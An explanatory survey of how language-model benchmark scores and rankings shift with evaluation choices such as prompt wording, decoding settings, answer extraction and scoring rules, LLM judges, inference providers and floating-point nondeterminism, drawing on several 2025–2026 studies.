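The leading models had near-perfect scores, so most questions may have been too easy for the prompt to matter. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two small models scored around 60% and didn't show a significant effect on the larger set either. However, the small models' results varied too much to pass any of the equivalence tests.

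*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. Its wrapper around lm-eval-harness alters the text of a benchmark without changing the right answers. Some alterations add typos or extra spaces, or remove words. Others put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, add a persona or emotional phrase, or paraphrase the question. Human annotators and a language model checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases still contained everything needed to answer.

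The table shows how many points each model's score dropped between the original prompt and the worst alteration in each group. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, without few-shot examples.

| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
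| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Tests with damaged words show how a model copes with careless typing, but they are less useful for comparing published scores, since evaluators rarely add typos to a benchmark. Padding and paraphrasing are more like the differences between two harnesses. On these alterations, Claude Opus 4.5 lost less than 2 points, while GPT-5 still lost almost 6 to paraphrasing. Using the worst alteration in each group also inflates the losses somewhat, because which one is worst depends partly on chance.

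Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's marks into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item arises because some questions are harder than others, and V_prompt because a model can answer the same question correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all ten prompts and a second under only five. Their average scores are 1 and 0.5, so V_item, the variance of those averages, is 0.0625. The variance across prompts is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so V_prompt, the mean of the two, is 0.125, or two-thirds of the total variance.

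In the experiment, this share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so V_prompt also includes any random variation between runs. A model can have both a high share and a high score if it answers almost everything correctly and its few errors depend on the prompt.

Ku changed the instructions and left the questions intact, whereas Romanou and colleagues mostly altered the questions. This may explain more of the difference between their results than the amount of reasoning does. GPT-5 did very little reasoning in Brittlebench, which could account for some of the difference, but when Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of damaged words fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Rewording the instructions may now make little difference to a strong model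 that reasons, even if changing the question still does. Both papers tested commercial models from 2025, so newer ones could be less sensitive to such changes.

### When configuration reverses a ranking

A prompt that costs every model 5 points does not change their order. Suppose model A leads model B under configuration c. Switching to configuration c′ puts B ahead only if

[s(B, c′) − s(B, c)] − [s(A, c′) − s(A, c)] > s(A, c) − s(B, c)

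B overtakes A only if the switch raises B's score relative to A's by more than A's original lead. Models with similar scores can easily change places, but a model with a 30-point lead usually stays ahead.

Sclar and colleagues estimated how often changing the prompt format reverses which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

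In Brittlebench, a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure is high partly because it counts any swap between two models, however small the margin. Few-shot examples made the rankings more stable, but even the mildest alterations changed them on about half the tasks.

*SafetyRepro* gives a more systematic count. Let C be a list of configurations, N+ the number in which model A scores higher than B, and N− the number in which B scores higher. The rank-flip rate is

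ρ = min(N+, N−)/|C|

It is zero if neither model ever overtakes the other, and it cannot exceed 0.5.

The experiment covered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on five benchmarks. Besides TruthfulQA, BBQ and ToxiGen, these were XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes. The configurations combined these choices:

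- four prompt templates: a minimal one, one that gives the model a role, a detailed instruction, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning
- zero, three or five few-shot examples
- generative scoring with greedy decoding or with sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7, or log-likelihood scoring

Generative scoring gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations and log-likelihood scoring gives 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs works only with log-likelihood scoring, so it has 12 configurations. Each benchmark used one fixed sample of 292 or 295 questions. The table gives the highest rank-flip rate among the three pairs of models.

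| Benchmark | All configurations | Generative only | Log-likelihood only | Orders observed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | Not possible | 0.250 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations (47.9%) ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority. An evaluator who picked one of the 48 at random would have been almost equally likely to rank either model higher.

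Much of this disagreement is between the two scoring methods. The highest rate falls to 13/36 (0.361) within generative scoring and to zero within log-likelihood scoring, where all 12 configurations ranked the three models in the same order. If there were no ties, one model of the pair must have won 23 or 25 of the 36 generative configurations and lost all 12 log-likelihood configurations.

Holding the scoring method constant doesn't always help. On ToxiGen, the share of configurations that went against the majority was highest within log-likelihood scoring, at 5 of 12. On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration, though one ranking required sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

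As printed in the paper, the minimal and role-based templates have a slot only for the question, while the other two also have one for the answer options. Switching between these two kinds of template may therefore change the form of the task as well as the wording, so the grid can't isolate the effect of wording.

The rate also counts a lead of one question out of 295 the same as a lead of 50. The models' scores were often close. On ToxiGen they averaged 76%, 80% and 81%, so small effects were enough to reorder them. Results from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters don't establish how often configuration would reverse the ranking of larger or less evenly matched models.

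The models also ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits, as they might on an ordinary graphics card. This compression probably doesn't explain the reversals, because the order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons with 16-bit weights.

The researchers also picked the configurations by hand, which is a more basic limit. Each choice has a precedent in published work, but the list isn't a representative sample of what evaluators do. Without the step-by-step template and the higher temperature, which have the weakest precedents, the rate on TruthfulQA falls to 11 of 27, or 0.407, and the rate on CrowS-Pairs falls to zero. The TruthfulQA rate would also have fallen, to about a third, if the list had contained 36 log-likelihood configurations instead of 12 and all had agreed as before. A rate above zero means that at least two configurations on the list disagree about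 which model is better, but the size of the rate depends on what else is on the list.

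## Generation settings, answer extraction and scoring rules

After setting the prompt, the evaluator must decide how long the model's reply can be, how the software picks each token, how a program finds the answer and how to handle replies without one. Berriche and colleagues' September 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks measured how these decisions affect scores.

The audit covers eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Many questions are multiple choice, while others ask the model to rate the severity of a software flaw or name the group behind an attack. The ten models are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four open-weight models specialized in cybersecurity. The researchers identified 15 kinds of failure and checked each benchmark for all of them. They found 34 cases in 120 checks, at least two per benchmark.

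The researchers measured most effects in one of two ways. Re-scoring applies a different extraction or scoring rule to stored replies, so any change in the score must come from the rule. Re-generation changes the prompt or a generation setting and runs the model again, so the difference can also include random variation between runs, which the audit did not measure. For some prompt failures neither method was possible, so the researchers compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones, which is weaker evidence.

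### Replies that end before the answer

RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, comes with a script that stops the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model that reasons before answering, wrote a line break early in its reasoning, so the script received empty replies and gave the model 0.0%. After a fix, the same model scored 85.9%.

The repair removed the stop sequence, raised the output limit from 100 tokens to 2,048 and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer. The 100-token limit could also have cut the reasoning short, so removing the stop sequence alone might have recovered fewer points.

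SecEval's script limits replies to five tokens, which is enough for an answer of a few letters. The Azure service the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The script stored the error messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D. A handful matched the answer key by accident, which produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

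For a third benchmark, CyberMetric, the paper specifies sampling at a temperature of 1.0, restricted to the more likely tokens, but the script sets no decoding options, so in practice it uses greedy decoding. For eight of the ten models, the two methods gave scores within 3 points of each other. But Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with sampling.

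Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised Primus-Merged's correct answers on CyberMetric from 86 to 286 out of 500. The researchers report that 274 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, so 237 must have become right and 37 wrong. CyberMetric's prompt ends by asking for the format "ANSWER: X", and under greedy decoding the model often continued the instructions instead of answering. Sampling prevented this on many questions, so the gain did not reflect greater knowledge. With a clearer prompt and greedy decoding, the model scored 86.0%, so most of the 40-point effect depended on a badly written prompt.

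Reading a few of the replies would have revealed most of these failures. An evaluator who looks only at the final percentages could easily miss them, because a low score is not surprising for a small model.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

With sampling switched on, a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects scores on mathematics tests. They ran nine open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 20 times each. The tests included AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 percentage points each, and AMC 2023, which has 40 worth 2.5 each.

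They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper end looks too high. If a model has a chance pᵢ of answering question i correctly, and its replies to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score on n questions is

SD = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n ≤ 1 / (2√n)

The standard deviation across runs can be at most 9.1 points for 30 questions and 7.9 for 40, so the figure of 15 points probably describes the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Either way, a single run on AIME can't separate two models that are a few points apart. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that developers had built by further training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and found that the reported gains on AIME 2024 fell within the range of the original model's runs.

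They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging ten runs divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2, which brings it below 3 points for a 30-question test. Five runs may not be enough, as *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can disagree.

Temperature also changes the average score. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, varying it from 0 to 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to produce better but less stable scores.

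Newer results fit the same pattern. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 under three evaluation seeds, even though each score was already an average of eight attempts per question. Averaged over four competition exams, its scores were 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%, so using more questions removed most of the variation.

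The seed often has little effect on scores for larger benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-language models, reports results from running each model three times on every benchmark. Nearly 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The notable exception was a 100-question test, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

### Finding and marking the answer

RedSage-Bench's script applies three extraction rules to the same replies, and its developers don't specify which result is the official score. Exact match requires the reply to be only the right letter, prefix match requires it to begin with the right letter, and the third rule uses a search pattern to find the letter. If a model answered the weather question with "C. Drought, because the air is sinking", the reply would fail exact match but pass prefix match.

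| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Search pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Across the three scoring rules, the scores of five of the ten models varied by less than 2 points, while the other five varied by at least 24. Primus-Merged scored either 0.3% or 80.0% depending on the rule, because it usually gave the right letter and then continued in prose. RedSage-Qwen3, which the benchmark's developers also made, trails Llama by 50 points under exact match but is level with it under prefix match.

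More complicated answers are harder to extract. In one task, models rate a software flaw with a CVSS vector, a coded string that describes how an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. CTI-Bench, a threat intelligence benchmark, extracts the last vector anywhere in the reply. AthenaBench, which has a similar task, searches only the last line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same replies. The rules gave different results in 30.4% of the replies where at least one of them found a vector.

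Extraction can also reverse rankings on general benchmarks. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B scores above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when a search pattern extracts the answers, but below it when people or a language model extract them. The pattern misses some answers in bold, in italics or in a box. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that search patterns lowered many of its 36 models' scores and changed their ranks. Some of the loss came from replies the patterns couldn't parse, and some from answers they extracted but failed to match with the key. The paper treated another language model's verdicts as correct, so any mistakes in them affect its estimates.

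Better answer extraction doesn't always change the ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction rules for Korean and re-scored every reply, and the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the old one. Models had been told to put the final answer in a box, and a fallback rule covered replies without one, which may explain why there was little left to gain.

Even when the extracted answer is clear, the evaluator has to decide what earns credit. In one CTI-Bench task, models name the group behind an attack. One scoring rule accepts only the right group, and another also gives credit for related groups. Llama-3.3 named the right group in 22 of 50 cases and either the right group or a related one in 35, so the same answers score 44% or 70% depending on the rule.

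The choice between log-likelihood and generative scoring had an even larger effect on RedSage-Bench.

| Model | Log-likelihood scoring | Generative scoring, search pattern | Generative scoring, language model as extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |

Gemma-4 leads Qwen3.6 by 27 points in the first column and trails it by 40 in the second. The two are almost equal in the last column, which comes from the audit's own harness, but that harness also changed other settings. Log-likelihood scoring seems to have understated Qwen3.6's score because it doesn't let the model reason first. The search pattern seems to have understated Gemma-4's, apparently because the model had trouble answering in the required form. Differences this large were unusual. Across the eight open-weight models, the median gap between log-likelihood scoring and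 the search pattern was 2.8 points.

### Two right answers out of a thousand

In one CTI-Bench task, the model has to match each of 1,000 descriptions of software flaws with a code for the underlying type of weakness. Only two of Gemma-4's replies contained a readable code, and both codes were right. Another 945 replies contained text but no code, and the remaining 53 were empty.

Let c be the number of right answers, v the number of readable replies and n the number of questions. The benchmark's script drops unreadable replies and reports

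c / v = 2 / 2 = 100%

If unreadable replies count as wrong, the score is

c / n = 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

The two scores are related by

c / n = (c / v) × (v / n) = 100% × 0.2%

The last factor is the share of replies that were readable. If an evaluator publishes this share with either score, readers can calculate the other score.

Dropping the unreadable replies means assuming that the model would have been right as often on those questions as on the readable ones, while counting them as wrong means assuming that it would have missed every one. Without either assumption, the number of right answers could be anywhere from c to c + (n − v), here from 2 to 1,000. The two readable replies therefore give almost no information about how well Gemma-4 knows the subject. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task with their own prompt, settings and extractor, the model scored 70.9%.

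GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% on the same task. Gemma-4 is 26 points ahead of it if the evaluator drops unreadable replies, 74 points behind if they count as wrong, and about 3 points behind after the repairs. Counting them as wrong is still the safer rule, because it doesn't reward a model for failing to answer. But if a model scores very low under this rule, the evaluator should read its replies before concluding that it is weak.

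Small distortions in a score are harder to spot than a suspicious 100%. On CTI-Bench's multiple-choice task, Qwen3.6 scored 74.9% on the replies that the script could read and 67.2% on all 2,500 questions. Dividing 67.2 by 74.9 shows that the script could read about 90% of the replies.

### Averaging over questions or over subjects

An evaluator can combine the marks for individual questions by averaging over all questions (the micro average) or by averaging the subject scores (the macro average), and the two methods can rank different models first. In a small version of MMLU with 100 questions on computer security and 400 on law, law would make up 80% of the micro average but 50% of the macro average.

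| Model | Computer security | Law | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 330 of 500 (66%) | 75% |
| B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 340 of 500 (68%) | 68.75% |

Model B gets ten more questions right, so it has the higher micro average, which is the score MMLU's official script computes. Model A has the higher macro average because computer security, where it leads by 20 points, counts as much as the whole law section. Both averages are valid. A macro average makes sense for measuring breadth, but it depends heavily on the smallest subjects, where chance has the most influence.

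Averaging over subjects and averaging over questions give very different scores only when subjects differ greatly in size and a model's accuracy varies with that size. RedSage-Bench has four parts with 5,000 questions each and one with 10,000. Qwen3.6's score of 85.9% is the average of the five parts. Weighting by questions would raise it to 86.6%, because the model did best on the largest part. The choice of average can also have little effect on rankings. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, ranked 40 models by their average over 100 tasks and by their average over 13 categories of task, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

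### When a language model is the judge

Search patterns can't grade open-ended replies, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts for which a judge compares two models' answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept the 500 prompts and the answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini fixed and changed only the judging. The judge, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the average of the two verdicts determined whether GPT-4.1 mini won, lost or tied.

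Three runs of the unchanged setup gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between any two runs. The totals alone therefore make the judge look more stable than it is.

The changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 against it. If U prompts move up, D move down, and each moves by d points, then for N prompts

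change in the total = (U − D) × d / N

share of prompts changed = (U + D) / N

If each change were worth 25 points, one step on the judge's five-step scale, the total over 496 prompts would rise by 7 × 25 / 496, or 0.35 points. If all 105 changes had gone in the same direction, it would have risen by 5.3 points. The actual rise was 1.2 points because the changes differed in size and the total also includes changes in how strongly the judge preferred the winner.

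Changing the judge's instructions, or the judge itself, could also leave the total almost the same.

| Change to the judging | Movement in the total | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 1.2 points | 21.2% |
| Criteria that put accuracy first | 0.5 points | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | 4.1 points | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.2 points | 38.3% |

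Some results change even when the same setup is rerun, so Yorke subtracts the average rate of such changes for the two setups. This leaves an excess of 6.7 points for the accuracy-first criteria. The figure for Gemini is less certain because it comes from a single run in May, while the main experiment took place in October.

A judge can also be consistent without being better. When GPT-4.1 gave a verdict without reasoning, reruns changed just 5.6% of outcomes, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The prompt for this version also left out several other instructions, so the lack of reasoning may not be the whole cause.

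A steady total is enough to compare two models, but it isn't enough when a developer uses each verdict as a training label or to decide whether a particular reply is safe. Even the total can vary too much for a crowded ranking. In the three unchanged runs, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

The 21.2% figure is probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two almost evenly matched models and most of the instability was in close cases. Among comparisons scored as ties in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those scored as strong preferences for one answer. The study has almost no human verdicts for comparison, so it measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

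Total scores can also vary widely. On LiveMCPBench, a test of software tool use, they ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 unchanged runs. Both the model's work and the grading criteria varied, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* didn't re-grade a fixed set of attempts, which would have separated the two effects. The default judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the LiveMCPBench paper recommends. The benchmark also includes human-written steps, but the grader uses them only if it fails to write its own criteria.

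With 95 tasks and an average score of 69.4%, independent luck on each task could produce a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points. It would be that high only if every task had the same chance of success, and some are surely easier than others. The observed standard deviation across 23 runs was 5.4 points. An estimate from so few runs is rough, but it suggests that something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a temporary problem with the tools, causing errors in the same direction that didn't cancel out.

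Judges do much better when they have an answer key. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 extracted each answer and compared it with the key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the stored replies of the other nine models and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 99.6% of 437,508 cases. Human reviewers found GPT-5.4 right on 113 of 120 replies chosen because they were hard to grade.

### How the rankings moved

Finally, Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models through their own harness. They kept each benchmark's questions and answer keys but used greedy decoding, each model's own chat template, longer output limits where needed and GPT-5.4 to extract answers. They counted unreadable replies as wrong. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

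GPT-5.4 is the exception only because of how the researchers counted. They list no change in its rank on SecEval, which is possible only if they took the 81.4% from the repaired script as its original score. Using that score also reproduces the shift they list for every other model. With the 0.3% from the unrepaired script, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first.

The correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.03 on SecEval, about what two random orders would give. On MMLU's 100 computer-security questions, it was −0.47. The top three models in the original ranking on those questions were all specialised for cybersecurity, and they fell four to seven places. On the other six benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.73.

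The changes in rank don't seem to come from random variation in which questions a benchmark contains. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, each of the 35 shifts of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They resampled only the new scores and treated the original ranking as fixed, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. On five of the eight benchmarks, changing how models generated their replies reordered the models more than changing how answers were extracted, so the new extractor wasn't the main cause overall.

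A shift of several places in the ranking can still reflect a small difference in accuracy. On CyberMetric, the original scores ranged from 1.0% to 96.8%. Once every model could give a readable answer, the scores ranged from 85.2% to 96.2%, and most were close together. The top three models on SecBench scored 89.7%, 89.1% and 87.7%, with margins of error of more than 2 points.

The new ranking depends on the auditors' choices, just as the old one depended on the benchmark developers'. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their harness is the correct one. They name four choices that others could reasonably make differently: using a language model to extract answers, counting unreadable replies as wrong, giving no credit for related attackers, and using generative instead of log-likelihood scoring.

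The objection is stronger against some of the auditors' changes than others. An error message clearly shouldn't be graded as GPT-5.4's answer, but people disagree about whether a model should lose marks for ignoring the requested format. The auditors found that none of the eight benchmarks was designed to test formatting, so they ignored it when scoring. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts a missing answer as wrong, partly because following instructions in the test's language is a skill. A company whose software has to read the replies automatically might prefer that rule.

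Many benchmarks left settings unspecified, so some of the original rankings also depend on the auditors' decisions. On MMLU's computer-security questions, the original ranking matches the generative scores, although MMLU's official code compares the probabilities of the answer letters.

The audit's raw replies are public, so anyone who disagrees with how it handled extraction, unreadable replies or partial credit can re-score them and produce another ranking. Switching to log-likelihood scoring would require running the models again and would exclude GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose interfaces did not provide the necessary probabilities.

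## Model servers, software versions and agent scaffolds

An evaluator can copy a benchmark's prompt, extraction rule and scoring rule exactly and still get a different score, because the model's replies also depend on the hardware and software used to host it, which the task definition doesn't cover. Either can change from one week to the next. If the model works as an agent, its results also depend on the tools it can use and the computer it uses them on.

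### One open model, several providers

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones need expensive hardware, so many evaluators pay a provider to run them. Several providers usually offer the same model. Epoch AI tested whether the choice of provider matters by sending the GPQA-Diamond questions to different providers and keeping everything else constant.

The test covered gpt-oss-120b at each of its three reasoning levels, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each. It also ran GLM-4.6 on the retail part of tau-bench, where one model acts as a customer service agent and a second plays the customer. The software retried failed requests up to three times and marked the answer wrong if there was still no reply.

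Scores differed between providers for every model, by more for some models than for others. Epoch AI found several faults behind the differences:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived in a short time. This mainly affected GLM-4.6 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.
- Some returned empty replies, or replies that broke off before reaching the token limit.
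- Some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised, which cut off long replies.
- Amazon Bedrock did not get the correct reasoning level from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.
- A few replies took longer than the 10 minutes allowed, and occasionally a model repeated part of its reply until it ran out of tokens.

Epoch AI left out providers whose limits were too low to run a model properly. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens, which some providers don't allow.

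Failed requests lower a score just as unreadable replies do, so a low score in this test doesn't necessarily mean a provider runs the model badly. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers because it was testing the providers. For the scores it publishes on models, it normally makes sure no errors remain.

Providers had noticeably more trouble with GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this is common because new models often launch with bugs that take time to fix. Scores from the first days after a release, which are the ones people most want to see, are therefore among the least reliable. Evaluators can use the developer's own service as a reference, but they may not want to send it confidential test questions.

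The interface through which an evaluator sends requests can also affect scores. Nearly every provider accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, but it doesn't always support everything a model can do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports scores up to 3% higher on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Both companies were measuring their own products, but an evaluator who uses one interface for all models could understate some models' scores.

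Providers also use different backends, or inference engines, such as vLLM and SGLang. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of greedy decoding, cites a comparison of five engines in which the choice of engine alone changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, with the same weights and hardware. This figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the usual effect.

### Why greedy decoding can give different replies

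With greedy decoding, the same prompt should always get the same reply. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total when it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,234 again, which also rounds to 1,230. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

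A language model needs a vast number of such sums to compute each token's probability. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of addition can vary. A server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. In a large batch, there are enough sums for each GPU core to compute whole ones. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add up the partial results. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding, depends on how many other people are using the server.

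*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a different, widespread explanation, attributing the changing order of calculations to variable scheduling of the GPU's parallel threads. Thinking Machines quotes this account and argues that it misses the main cause. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time, and the operations a model normally uses to process a prompt don't depend on which core finishes first. If Thinking Machines is right, evaluators who run a model on their own machine can get identical replies by sending identical batches, but users of a shared server can't because they don't control the rest of the batch.

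Rounding changes the reply only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two greedy runs produced the same text up to a certain word. For the next word, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. The runs then continued from different texts, and such differences can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

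The number format determines how coarse the rounding is. BF16, the usual format for running language models, and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 uses fewer of them for precision. FP32 uses 32 bits and is much more precise. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across these setups, in percentage points.

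| Benchmark and number format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME 2024, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME 2024, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

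Other papers quote the highest figure as a variation of "up to 9%", which understates the spread between scores. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17.5 points apart, or at least six questions on a 30-question exam. However, the true standard deviation is probably somewhat lower than this estimate from 12 scores, because 9.15 is just above the limit of 9.1 points calculated earlier for independent luck on 30 questions.

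The effect was much smaller on MATH500, which has 500 questions. Rounding moves the model from one plausible reply to another, and over many questions the gains and losses mostly cancel out. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts got a different reply. Scores may change much less than this, because two replies can differ in wording and still give the same answer.

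Evaluators can remove this variation, but doing so slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tests a deterministic mode of the SGLang engine, which gives the same results regardless of the batch. In 50 trials, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. *Vega-Fafnir* cites a loss of up to 63% in matrix-multiplication throughput from such methods, which would make those multiplications take up to 2.7 times as long.

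Using FP32 takes more memory, although Yuan and colleagues reduce the extra memory needed by storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. Du and colleagues repeat only the last step of the calculation in FP32, when the leading tokens have similar scores. This adds about 4% to the response time. On one type of GPU, it raised the share of identical replies by 22 to 36 percentage points, but it stopped helping with batches of eight or more.

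Deterministic inference helps find bugs and lets a second team check that it has repeated a run exactly. It doesn't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability, because it only ensures that the model produces the same one of several almost equally likely replies every time. Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators with enough compute sample several replies to each question and report the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for those who report a single greedy run.

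### Models, software and data that change over time

Evaluators can't rerun a test on a model that is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how consistently models could extract the rules and conditions from a prompt. It tested only models from one commercial provider, between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, the provider had retired ten of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight in the main ranking.

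Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still use them to check and correct the analysis. The models were open-weight, so others could run many of them elsewhere, but that would not recreate the particular software and settings of the service Sarkar had tested. Sarkar also points out that users can't verify which weights a provider is running. If a provider changes a model without changing its name, the effect looks the same as random variation.

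An earlier version of the study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later found that the study's software timed out any request after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, which was likely to affect models that reason at length. In a new test, eight of 11 models failed to produce valid output within 1,500 tokens, but all succeeded with 8,000. One took 77.7 seconds, so it would still have timed out in the original software. Sarkar withdrew the finding, but the cause remains unconfirmed because the original models had been retired by then.

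In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) reran three benchmarks in which language models grade replies to people seeking mental health support. Old results held up well where the original models were still available. On CounselBench, most scores were within 0.05 of the originals. On MentalBench, scores were nearly identical when GPT-4o judged the same models as in the original study, but some scores for newer or substituted models moved by more than a point. The researchers think the model versions available now probably behave differently from those in the original study. They could not repeat MentalChat16K exactly because its judges were no longer available, and newer judges gave the same replies lower scores.

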